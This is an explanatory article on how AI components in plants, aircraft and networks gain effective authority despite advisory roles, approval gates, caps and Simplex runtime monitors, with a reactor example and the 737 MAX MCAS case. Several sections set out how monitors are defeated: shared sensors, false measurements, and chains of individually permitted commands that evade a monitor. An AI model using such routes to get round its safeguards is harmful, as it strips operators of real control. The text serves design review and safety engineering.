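# How an AI component gains effective authority in a system designed to limit it, and how design reviews test for this

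## What it means for a component to have authority

In an automated system, authority is a component's power to decide what the whole system does. A thermostat has authority over a boiler, but a navigation app has no formal authority over a car, because the driver turns the wheel. Designers who add an artificial intelligence (AI) component to a power station, an aircraft or a hospital ward often want it to have no more authority than the navigation app, so they specify that the component only advises, that a person must approve its actions, or that a safety device can overrule it.

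*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, lists advising plant operators among the established and potential uses of AI in critical infrastructure. The agencies also warn that operators who rely too heavily on an AI component can overlook safety information that the component misses, and can lose the skill to run the equipment by hand.

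*Nominal authority* is what a component may decide or command according to its design documents. *Effective authority* is the degree to which its output settles the outcome in practice, including when that output is wrong. A driver in a strange city who takes every turn an app suggests gives the app a good deal of effective authority, even though no document records this. Wrong outputs are important to this definition because only they show whether the driver is checking the app's suggestions. As long as the app is right, a driver who checks each turn and one who checks none will arrive at the same address.

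The economists Aghion and Tirole drew a similar distinction in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems, which can gain real authority by picking the options and framing the trade-offs while managers keep the formal sign-off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a more mechanical gap, in which a system's technical access exceeds its authorisation. For example, an advisory program might run under an account that can also change settings.

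Official scales can miss the authority a component has in practice. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sorts AI systems into four levels based on the role that designers assign them. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information with no link to decisions, while level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A level 1 assistant would presumably remain at level 1 even if crews adopted every suggestion it made.

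### An invented example

In an invented example, a chemical reactor runs a reaction that gives off heat, and cooling water carries the heat away. An AI tool, which the designers call advisory, reads the plant's measurements and recommends changes to the cooling-water flow. The operator on shift accepts or rejects each change. When the operator accepts, the control system moves the cooling valve, but it caps each change at 5 percentage points of full flow. If the temperature in the reactor passes a fixed limit, a simple safety device with no AI in it, called a high-temperature trip, opens the valve fully.

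The valve is the *actuator*, the part that acts on the world. (In a software system, the actuator is the credential or interface through which a change takes effect.) Both the trip and the operator's accepted setting can command the valve, so the plant needs *arbitration logic*, the rules that decide which command reaches the actuator when several sources send one. The trip is also an *override*, a way for a person or safety function to cancel or replace a component's command.

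### A test in two questions

A reviewer can get a first estimate of a component's effective authority by asking:

1. If the component's output changed and all else stayed fixed, would the outcome change?
2. Could anyone, or any safety device, stop it in time?

To keep "all else" equal, the reviewer should hold the reactor, the procedures and the operator's habits fixed, but let the operator respond to the new output as that operator really would. A reviewer who also holds the operator's click fixed will always find that an adviser has no authority, regardless of how the plant actually works.

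A claim that a component has authority must also name the outcome it has authority over. The tool may well determine the flow of water over the next ten minutes and still be unable to overheat the vessel. Authority also varies from one action to the next within the same machine. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) stresses this by separating the permissions to propose, approve, execute and stop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency with no chance for the driver to correct it. The question of whether the car has authority over the driver needs a separate answer for each function.

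The second question depends partly on time, because someone has to notice the wrong output, work out what to do and act, and the action has to take effect before the harm occurs. Some machinery runs too fast for this. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of fuel injection in a car engine, which no person can supervise live, so engineers must build the limits in beforehand.

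Authority also requires the means to act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, say the capacity to intervene depends on enough understanding to see that action is necessary and enough causal influence to carry it out. They argue that giving people responsibility without that influence creates an illusion of human control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives a medical example in which a physician disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion and corrects it, and the correction must then take effect. If the software overrules the correction, the physician can edit the conclusion but has no authority over it.

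If the first answer is yes and the second is no, the component has effective authority over that outcome, whatever its designers call it. If both answers are yes, the less reliable the safeguard is, the more authority the component has.

*MIL-STD-882E*, a 2012 system-safety standard from the US Department of Defense, uses a closely related test. It grades software by how much control the software has over hazardous hardware and by whether an independent party has time to detect a fault and intervene. The grade and the severity of the possible accident together determine how thoroughly engineers must examine the software.

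| Category | What the software does | Minimum work where an accident could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of planned detection and intervention before an accident | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act; or displays information on which an operator must act at once | The same as for category 1 |
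| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that another party must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent safeguards for each hazard | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| 4. Influential | Informs operators' decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
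| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies safety-significant information | None specific to safety |

Category 2 includes software that drives hardware, but also software that only displays information, if a wrong or late display would lead to an accident. The standard therefore does not automatically treat software as having less authority because it is "advisory".

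The reactor tool would probably go into category 3 based on its design documents, because an operator has to complete each command and independent safeguards back up the operator. But if the safeguards are not really independent, the tool belongs in category 2 or even 1, and the engineers who trusted the documents will have skipped the code analysis that might have exposed the mistake.

### Four ways of limiting a component

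Designers usually limit an AI component in one of four ways, or in several at once, and each comes with its own safety claim.

The mildest form of authority is advice. An *advisory system* recommends an action, and a person carries it out. To call a system advisory is to claim that nothing happens unless a competent person has judged the recommendation sound and acted on it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying distinction to older research on automation in aircraft and robots. In that research, automated monitoring gives people information, whereas automated action issues directives and takes effect by default.

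An *approval gate* is one step closer to action than advice. The machine prepares a change and carries it out once a person consents. The designers claim that a person examines every proposal and refuses the bad ones. In daily work, a gate differs from advice mostly in how much effort it requires. A person who follows advice has to carry it out and may notice a problem while doing so, whereas approving a change at a gate takes one click. The invented reactor tool, whatever its designers call it, works through a gate. For the designers' claim to hold, the person must be able to judge proposals and refuse them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse as requirements. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* would add the ability to ask for further checks.

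Designers can also restrict the commands themselves, with a *limit on their size or rate*. A program rejects or trims any command outside fixed bounds, without judging whether the command is wise. Manheim and Homewood mention medical infusion pumps, which have set dose ranges and flow rates, and automatic flight guidance, which crews may use only within specified altitudes, speeds and weather. A size limit, such as the reactor's 5-point cap, restricts how far a single command can go, and a rate limit restricts how fast commands can add up. The claim is that one wrong command can do little damage, and that a run of them takes long enough for someone to notice.

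A *runtime monitor* watches the running system and intervenes before the system crosses a safety limit. In the *Simplex architecture*, the monitor transfers control from the unverified component to a simpler, verified backup controller. This is the most ambitious of the claims, because the system is supposed to stay safe no matter how the AI component errs. The reactor's trip is a crude example, since its backup controller can only open the valve fully.

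Advice and approval gates bear on the first of the two questions, because they are meant to break the link between the component's output and the outcome. A runtime monitor bears on the second. A limit on commands bears partly on both, since it reduces the effect of an output and gives somebody time to stop the next output.

### Control and oversight

In these designs, the phrase "human in the loop" covers two quite different jobs. A person exercising *control* acts on each decision, while a person exercising *oversight* watches and intervenes when needed.

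Baum and Laux distinguish control from oversight by the person's causal role. A person in control acts as a gate, because the process produces no output without their contribution. An overseer acts as a switch, able to stop or redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. They illustrate this with two neighbouring levels on the scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts anyway. The human's role differs in kind between the two levels, although the scale treats the change as one more increment. If the operator leaves the desk, the computer carries out none of its proposals at level 5 and all of them at level 6. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking whether a deployed system acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction.

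Manheim and Homewood instead distinguish control from oversight by time and purpose. They define control as operational measures, taken before or during operation, that prevent failures. Oversight detects failures, remedies them or creates incentives against future ones, and it can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control. The two papers' accounts match in most cases but differ on a person monitoring a live dashboard. Baum and Laux would call that person an overseer throughout, if properly prepared for the role, whereas Manheim and Homewood would call the monitoring "active oversight" and the intervention it triggers "control". The label matters little as long as the reviewer records what happens when the person does nothing.

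The reactor operator exercises both control, when deciding on each change, and oversight, when monitoring the vessel's temperature. Baum and Laux see a tension between the two. Taking part in a process keeps a person engaged with it but can reduce the critical distance that an overseer needs. Their remedies include a second overseer elsewhere in the organisation, who looks at patterns across many decisions. An engineer who read the week's accepted changes would fill that role, but too late to stop any of them.

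Placing a person inside or outside the decision chain does not guarantee that they make a difference. Baum and Laux argue that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, but does so without judgement, provides no oversight even though the process depends on them. They suggest that a well-prepared overseer outside the chain may protect people better. According to Manheim and Homewood, the developer or deployer must show that the particular method of oversight is sufficient for the particular risk, which takes more than saying that there is a human in the loop.

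### The argument that the reactor tool has no authority

The designers of the invented reactor could make such a case on paper. The tool cannot move the valve itself, because the operator must accept every change, and a trained operator will reject a change that makes no sense. If the operator accepts a bad change, the cap limits it to 5 percentage points, which is too little to endanger the vessel, and the operator can reverse it. If several bad changes get through in a row and the vessel heats up, the trip opens the valve fully, regardless of what the tool recommends or the operator has accepted. The designers could conclude that no output of the tool can overheat the reactor, and that the tool therefore has no authority over the plant's safety.

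Many reviewers would find this persuasive, and each step may be true of the plant as drawn. It can fail by three routes.

The trip works through the same valve that the tool adjusts, so a stuck valve can keep the trip from working just when the tool is wrong. If both also rely on the same thermometer, a false reading can do the same.

An operator who has accepted hundreds of sound recommendations may stop checking new ones, and then approve wrong changes as easily as right ones.

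When the temperature starts to rise, the override logic may have the trip switched off, for example during start-up or maintenance, or may give another command priority over it.

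## Theory: the assumptions behind a limit on authority

The designers' argument for the reactor tool ends with the high-temperature trip. Control engineers have studied this kind of safeguard for decades, often as the Simplex architecture, and have proved that it works under certain conditions. A reviewer needs to know those conditions, because if any of them doesn't hold in the real plant, the tool can have more authority than the design documents specify.

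### How the Simplex architecture works

A Simplex system has four parts besides the machinery it controls, which engineers call the plant. The *unverified controller* does the everyday work. It may perform very well, but nobody can prove that it is safe, for instance because it is a neural network. The *backup controller* is simpler and less capable, and engineers can show in advance that it keeps the plant safe. A *monitor* tracks the state of the plant, and a *switch* connects one of the two controllers to the actuator. The system repeats the same steps many times over:

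1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this command would lead to.
3. If the backup could still keep the plant safe from that state, the switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If it could not, the switch sends the backup's command instead.

A safety check must look beyond the next state because physical systems have inertia. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

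Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use a small ground rover whose backup controller only brakes. At speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a*, the rover needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 4 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 4 metres. The backup can prevent a collision only if it takes over while the nearest obstacle is further away than the stopping distance. Phan and colleagues call the set of states that meet this condition the *recoverable region*.

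A real monitor also takes time to react, and the unverified controller stays in control until it does. Suppose the rover's monitor needs half a second, during which the controller accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. The rover covers 2.25 metres in that time, reaches 5 metres per second and then needs another 6.25 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore start to react when the obstacle is 8.5 metres away, more than twice the plain braking distance.

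The *switching condition* is therefore that the backup must still be able to keep the plant safe when it takes over, whatever the unverified controller commanded during the reaction delay.

### Setting the reactor's trip

Suppose the invented reactor must never exceed 150 °C, and that in the worst case its temperature rises by 2 °C a minute. The trip takes 1.5 minutes to respond, counting the lag in the thermometer and the time the valve takes to move. After the valve opens, the temperature overshoots by another 3 °C before the extra water takes effect. The highest temperature the vessel can reach is then:

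peak = trip setting + (rate of rise × delay) + overshoot

To keep the peak at or below 150 °C, the engineers must set the trip at 144 °C or lower, since 150 − (2 × 1.5) − 3 = 144.

At the worst rate of rise, the vessel is safe up to 150 °C but recoverable only up to 147 °C, because the overshoot uses up the last 3 degrees. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) calls it a common error to treat every safe state as recoverable. If an engineer made this error and set the trip at 149 °C, the temperature would peak at 155 °C even if the trip worked perfectly.

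Now suppose the trip only sounds an alarm, and a person has to open the valve. If that person needs four minutes to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and act, the delay grows from 1.5 to 5.5 minutes. With the same setting of 144 °C, the vessel peaks at 144 + 11 + 3 = 158 °C. The engineers would have to lower the setting to 136 °C, which may be so close to the normal operating temperature that the alarm sounds every day. A plant diagram can look much the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to find out who or what opens the valve.

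### The case for Simplex

Simplex is attractive mainly because nobody has to understand the AI component. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the safeguard takes no more work when the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they update the controller. This suits machine-learning systems, which engineers can rarely verify directly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the last line of defence for vehicles and robots that contain foundation models, a class that includes large language models.

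Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove a stronger result, in which even the backup controller can be wrong. Their decision module, which acts as both monitor and switch, always stores a sequence of commands that it has already verified to be permanently safe. For a self-driving car, the sequence might be to pull over and stay there.

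At each step, the unverified controller proposes a command and the backup controller extends it into a full sequence beginning with that command. The decision module checks whether the plant would stay safe throughout the sequence under every disturbance in the model. If so, the new sequence replaces the stored one. If not, or if the check takes too long, the module keeps the old sequence. It then carries out the first command of the stored sequence.

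The proof is by induction. The system starts with a safe sequence. At each step the module either keeps that sequence or replaces it with another safe one, and after the plant carries out the first command, the rest of the sequence is still safe. The plant therefore stays safe at every step, regardless of what either controller outputs.

A decision module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem, but it would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the unverified controller keeps full control as long as all its commands are recoverable and the backup and decision module never miss a safe sequence. In one of their simulations, neural networks steered a group of F-16 fighter aircraft across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew unsupervised, but with the decision module all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.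 The decision module let the networks choose the route without letting them cause a collision, which is what designers want from a limit on authority.

A safeguard of this type has also worked in service, although with conventional software and no AI. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 predicts the path of an emergency recovery and takes over if that path comes too close to the ground. The unverified controller is the human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The switching logic did not depend on why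 the pilot was failing to pull up, and the same would be true if the controller were a neural network that failed for reasons nobody understands.

The requirements for Auto GCAS also show what its designers gave up to make it acceptable. In order of priority, the system had to do no harm, avoid interfering with the pilot, and prevent collisions. It acts only after an alert pilot would have pulled up. In a 1995 study to find that point, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they must. The designers chose to have the system intervene within the last 1.5 seconds in which recovery is possible. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt it or switch it off.

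There were good reasons for these exceptions. Without the check for failed subsystems, a faulty navigation unit might cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. One pilot said a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off altogether. But during each exception the pilot's commands go through unchecked, so the safety claim covers only the rest of the flight.

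### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem holds for any output from the controllers, provided that nothing else fails. It requires correct measurements, a bounded delay, a working actuator, a backup that can act, and a platform that the unverified controller cannot disturb. It also requires an accurate model of the plant, since the monitor uses the model to predict what each command will do. Hobbs and colleagues note that guarantees derived from the model are invalid if the real system departs significantly from it.

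The delay is easy to underestimate. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a paper on telecommunication networks, warns designers not to treat the whole length of a control loop as time for safety checks, because choosing an action and carrying it out take up part of it. Al-Eryani adds that a monitor that works out the plant's state from a series of recent measurements gets a slightly old state, and that this lag adds to the delay. If an engineer at the reactor averaged a noisy thermometer's readings over two minutes, the average would run about one minute behind a steady rise. The vessel would then peak at 152 °C with the trip still set at 144 °C.

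The proof also takes the actuator for granted. In the equations of Mehmood and colleagues, the plant's next state depends on its present state, the command that the decision module sends, and disturbances from the environment. The command always takes effect, so a valve that ignores its command is outside the proof. At the reactor, the tool's constant small adjustments could wear out the valve it shares with the trip. (The Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which the next section covers, also involved a shared actuator.)

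Even with a working actuator, the backup must be strong enough to undo what the controller it replaces has done, so Al-Eryani requires it to have more power over the plant than that controller. It also needs a safe state to bring the system to. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop as a car can, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a swarm of such aircraft could fly in separate circles until a person intervenes. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) state the requirement formally: from every state in the permitted region, the safety layer must be able to find at least one action that it can verify as safe and that keeps the system within the region. The reactor's trip fails this requirement whenever the cooling-water pump is down, because opening the valve then has no effect.

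Engineers also have to know where the recoverable region ends. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching rules that take little computation are only as good as the mathematical certificates behind them, and become overcautious when those certificates are too restrictive. The guarantee is false if engineers draw the region too large. If they draw it too small, the backup keeps interrupting normal work, and operators may look for a way to turn it off.

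Finally, the unverified controller must not be able to disturb the safeguard through the equipment they share. An endless loop in the controller could delay the monitor, and a crash could take down the operating system they both run on. Mehmood and colleagues recommend time limits and separate hardware. According to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), drawing a system as a Simplex does not establish that its parts are independent. The safety case has to examine shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory.

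Data can also carry faults between the parts. Bansal and colleagues report that safety certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable machine-learning outputs. They derive conditions under which a car's collision safeguard may still use lane-marking positions detected by a neural network. Their analysis treats lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output, although both use the same sensor data. A dirty sensor could still cause errors in both, so a reviewer would have to examine sensor faults separately.

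### When the monitor can evaluate the switching condition

The assumption that measurements are accurate may be the hardest of these to meet. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state of the system, and add that reconstructing a partly hidden state from past data is error-prone. Zheng and colleagues expect the problem to persist in systems with foundation models. These systems turn camera images and other raw data into a structured description of the scene, and sensor noise and perception errors carry over into that description, which the monitor relies on.

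Al-Eryani's 2026 preprint examines whether a monitor can evaluate the switching condition when some of its measurements are false. It considers a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances the load between cells. The monitor relies partly on reports from handsets, and an attacker may own some of the handsets.

In general terms, the monitor can guarantee safety without interrupting a healthy network only if it has enough good measurements to determine whether the network is safe. If it has too few, an attacker can construct a safe history and an unsafe one that produce exactly the same measurements, and a better algorithm or a faster computer cannot tell them apart.

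The same thing can happen at the reactor without an attacker. A thermometer stuck at 140 °C reads 140 whether the vessel is at 140 or 160 °C, and no trip that uses only this thermometer can distinguish the two cases. Suppose the engineers add a second thermometer, and the two read 140 and 160. The trip still cannot identify the faulty one, but it can act on the higher reading. This protects the vessel, though one faulty thermometer can now shut down a healthy plant. With three thermometers, the trip can follow the two that agree, which protects the vessel and keeps a healthy plant running even if one thermometer is wrong.

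Al-Eryani found the same trade-off in a simulation. When the monitor accepted the attacker's version of events, the load deviated by about 53 times the safe limit. When the monitor acted on the worst state consistent with the measurements, the deviation peaked at 58 per cent of the limit, so the attacker no longer had authority over safety. But the attacker could still trigger the backup at will by driving the network towards the boundary, and so kept authority over whether the main controller ran.

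This is a single author's preprint based on a simplified linear model, and the full equivalence holds only if the measurements contain no random noise. But the argument about identical histories, which matters most to a reviewer, does not depend on the noise level. If the trip and the tool both rely on one thermometer, improving the trip's software will not help.

### A cap on each change does not cap the total

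The reactor's designers also relied on the cap of 5 percentage points per change. One such change may well be harmless, but the cap applies to each change separately. If the cooling flow starts at 60 per cent and the operator accepts six 5-point reductions in a row, it falls to 30 per cent. The tool has then halved the cooling without exceeding its limit. To the operator, the last step from 35 to 30 may look no different from the first step from 60 to 55.

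Al-Eryani's proof uses the same effect. To get past the monitor, the attacker needs a series of individually permitted commands that together push the network out of its safe set in a direction the monitor cannot detect. Such a series existed in 9 of the 14 configurations tested. In others, the controller had too few actuators to push the network that way. Engineers therefore have to work out for each plant whether small steps can add up to a dangerous one.

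A rate limit slows the decline but does not stop it. If the control system allows one change every ten minutes, the six reductions take 50 minutes from first to last, which helps only if someone looks at the trend during that time. Rejections may also only slow the decline. If an operator had an independent 50 per cent chance of rejecting each bad change, they would accept six in a row only once in 64 times, but a tool that kept repeating its proposals would still eventually reduce the flow to 30 per cent. (A later section reports how often people block wrong outputs.) A cumulative cap limits the total decline, for example by forbidding the tool to take the flow more than 10 points below a level set by an engineer. The tool could then make two reductions, and the control system would refuse the third.

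The missing cumulative cap can also undermine the trip. Suppose the engineers calculated a worst-case rise of 2 °C a minute at 55 per cent flow, assuming the tool could remove only 5 points. If the vessel heats at 4 °C a minute at 30 per cent flow, a trip set at 144 °C lets it reach 144 + 6 + 3 = 153 °C. The switching condition must cover everything the unverified controller can command, including the cumulative effect of a series of accepted changes.

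### The cost of shared causes

Designers often justify a system by counting its safeguards. If the operator and the trip each fail 1 time in 100, and fail independently, both fail only 1 time in 10,000. But a single false temperature reading could keep the trip from acting and also cause the operator to accept a bad change, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*.

The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate what it costs. The model divides each safeguard's failures into those that are its own and those that come from a shared cause and disable both safeguards at once. If *Q* is the probability that one safeguard fails and β (beta) is the shared fraction of its failures, then:

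probability that both fail ≈ β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)²

With *Q* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.001 and the independent part is 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, or 1 in 930. A reviewer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 11.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both safeguards fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| 1% | 5,050 |
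| 10% | 930 |
| 50% | 200 |
| All | 100 |

These figures are illustrative, not measurements from any plant. They show that shared failures soon dominate, and this changes which improvements are worth making. If 10 per cent of failures are shared, adding a third safeguard exposed to the same cause improves the odds only from 1 in 930 to about 1 in 1,000. Halving the shared fraction to 5 per cent instead, perhaps by giving the trip its own thermometer, improves them to about 1 in 1,700.

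The shared fraction may be high when the safeguards are computer programs. Two copies of a program with the same design flaw will fail on the same input, and Bansal and colleagues note that redundant computing remains vulnerable to such correlated faults, which are common in machine learning. Valiaveedu (2026) argues in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* that engineers should treat AI as a dependent failure mode instead of assuming independence, and recommends parallel deterministic systems called "Guardian Angels", such as a nuclear plant's reactor protection system and emergency diesel generators. By this reasoning, the invented reactor would gain more from a second cooling valve with its own thermometer than from a second AI tool that checked the first.

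### Formal and real authority

The mathematics of Simplex assumes that the switch always follows its rule. At an approval gate, the switch is a person, who may accept a proposal without examining it. The closest theory of this comes from the economics of organisations. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, work out when a person with the formal right to decide loses real authority to someone better informed.

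In their model, a supervisor and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical until someone investigates them, and at least one would be very harmful. The supervisor learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. The supervisor can always overrule the subordinate. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because she might choose something worse on her own. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

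If the supervisor is informed 10 per cent of the time and the subordinate 95 per cent, the subordinate settles 85.5 per cent of decisions (0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855) without the formal right to make any of them. The supervisor settles 10 per cent, and in the remaining 4.5 per cent neither is informed and nothing happens.

Much of what the model implies about the supervisor should also apply to a plant operator, who has limited time too. Aghion and Tirole find that supervisors with too many subordinates learn less about each proposal, and that supervisors are more likely to approve a proposal unexamined when the decision is urgent. They also find that a supervisor has less reason to investigate when the subordinate is well informed and wants much the same things as she does. In the simplest version of the model, if the chance that the subordinate proposes the supervisor's preferred project rises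 from 50 to 95 per cent, her gain from investigating falls to a tenth of what it was. An operator would have a similar reason to check a tool less as it improves.

The analogy is weaker on the subordinate's side. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate has his own interests and chooses how hard to work. If his supervisor investigates more, he expects her to overrule him more often, so he makes less effort. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should keep its supervisors somewhat overloaded, because this encourages subordinates to take initiative. The reactor tool does not become less accurate when the operator checks it, so their conclusion gives no reason to overload the operator.

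A machine may also behave worse than the model's subordinate when it lacks information. An uninformed subordinate admits it and recommends doing nothing, because a bad project would hurt him too. A tool working from a faulty thermometer can issue a recommendation that looks like any other. If the operator approves it, the tool settles 90 per cent of decisions instead of 85.5, and the extra 4.5 per cent are those where it has no information about the right answer.

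In the model, it also makes sense for the supervisor to approve a proposal unexamined only because the subordinate's favourite project is, on average, good for her. Aghion and Tirole describe a variant in which one of the plausible projects would cause her a loss. If she can verify the facts the subordinate gives her, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful project. Similarly, an approval gate could reject any cut in cooling until the operator has confirmed the vessel's temperature on an instrument that the tool does not use.

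## Accident investigation: a shared actuator in the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused a flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots had several ways to overrule MCAS and used some of them, but still lost control.

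MCAS gained its authority through an actuator and a sensor that it shared with the pilots, and any other controller in the same position could have gained it too. The accidents are therefore relevant to system architecture, but they don't show how AI components err, because MCAS was conventional software with no machine learning.

### How the commands added up

The actuator was the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, together with the electric motor that tilts it. Pilots *trim* an aircraft by setting the stabilizer's angle so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. The column moves the elevator, a hinged flap at the back of the stabilizer. On the 737 MAX, both MCAS and the switches on each pilot's control wheel could run the trim motor.

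The aircraft's engines are larger than those of the previous 737 and sit higher and further forward. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), this makes the control column feel lighter than regulations allow when the aircraft is close to a stall or turning hard. Boeing therefore had MCAS tilt the stabilizer nose-down at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, so that pilots would have to pull harder. MCAS acted only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. Airliners seldom fly at such angles, so MCAS would rarely have activated as long as its sensor worked.

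With a faulty sensor, events ran in this order:

1. MCAS read the angle of attack from one sensor, although the aircraft had two.
2. When the reading passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second. One command could move it by up to 2.5 degrees, which takes about nine seconds.
3. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high, MCAS issued a new command five seconds later.
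4. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from wherever it happened to be, regardless of how far earlier commands had already moved it.
5. After several commands, the stabilizer could be so far out of trim that the crew could not hold the nose up with the elevator alone.

The arbitration logic gave the pilots priority while they held a trim switch, and returned the stabilizer to MCAS five seconds after they let go. Even a brief tap on the switch reset MCAS, allowing it to issue another command. MCAS would have issued only one command if the pilot never touched the switch, but partly correcting each command would have left the stabilizer further out of trim each time. Suppose a pilot takes back 1.5 degrees after every 2.5-degree command. The stabilizer ends each round 1 degree further nose-down, and after five rounds it is 5 degrees out of trim, twice what a single command can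 do. The invented reactor's cap has the same flaw, since it limits each change but not the total.

### What happened to the pilots' overrides

The 737 already had a protection against a stabilizer that moved the wrong way. If a pilot pulled the column back while the flight computer was trimming the nose down, a cutout switch stopped the stabilizer. The signal that engaged MCAS bypassed this switch because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back. But the bypass also applied when the sensor was wrong, so pulling back, a natural response to a falling nose, no longer stopped the stabilizer.

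The crew could also stop MCAS with a pair of switches between the seats that disconnected the trim motor. This also disabled the pilots' own trim switches, which used the same motor, so the crew then had to turn a trim wheel by hand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, points out in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the wheel takes more force to turn the faster the aircraft flies and the further it is out of trim. A crew that disconnected the motor before correcting the trim therefore lost the easiest way to correct it.

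The pilots always had formal authority over MCAS, but their ability to exercise it depended on recognising the fault early and using the overrides in the right order.

### MCAS gained authority after its first assessment

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, where a small movement of the stabilizer has a large effect. Press reports commonly put the limit of this early version at 0.6 degrees per command. During flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further. The FAA gives a maximum of 2.5 degrees per command for the certified aircraft. If both figures are right, the largest command roughly quadrupled.

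The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported that Boeing had analysed the effects of failures for Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which covered only high speeds, but found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after that revision. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing had concluded that high speed was the critical case and that the low-speed extension did not require a new analysis.

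The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both accident investigations, reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016 and had pilots re-evaluate the hazards in a motion simulator, but that the hazard rating did not change.

Boeing's argument about high speed is reasonable for a single command, since moving the stabilizer 2.5 degrees at low speed may disturb the aircraft no more than a smaller movement at high speed. But the argument is weaker for a series of commands, because an aircraft speeds up as it climbs away from an airport, and a stabilizer that moved at low speed then has more effect.

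### What Boeing assumed about the pilots

Boeing did consider the possibility that MCAS might act when it should not. It rated this hazard "major" in normal flight, the second-lowest of four levels, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating mattered because it determined how strict the safety requirements would be, and it depended on what the pilots would do. The NTSB lists four assumptions that Boeing used:

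- Pilots will readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- Countering it will not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots will act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the column, for instance by trimming.
- Trained crews will follow the procedures they have memorised.

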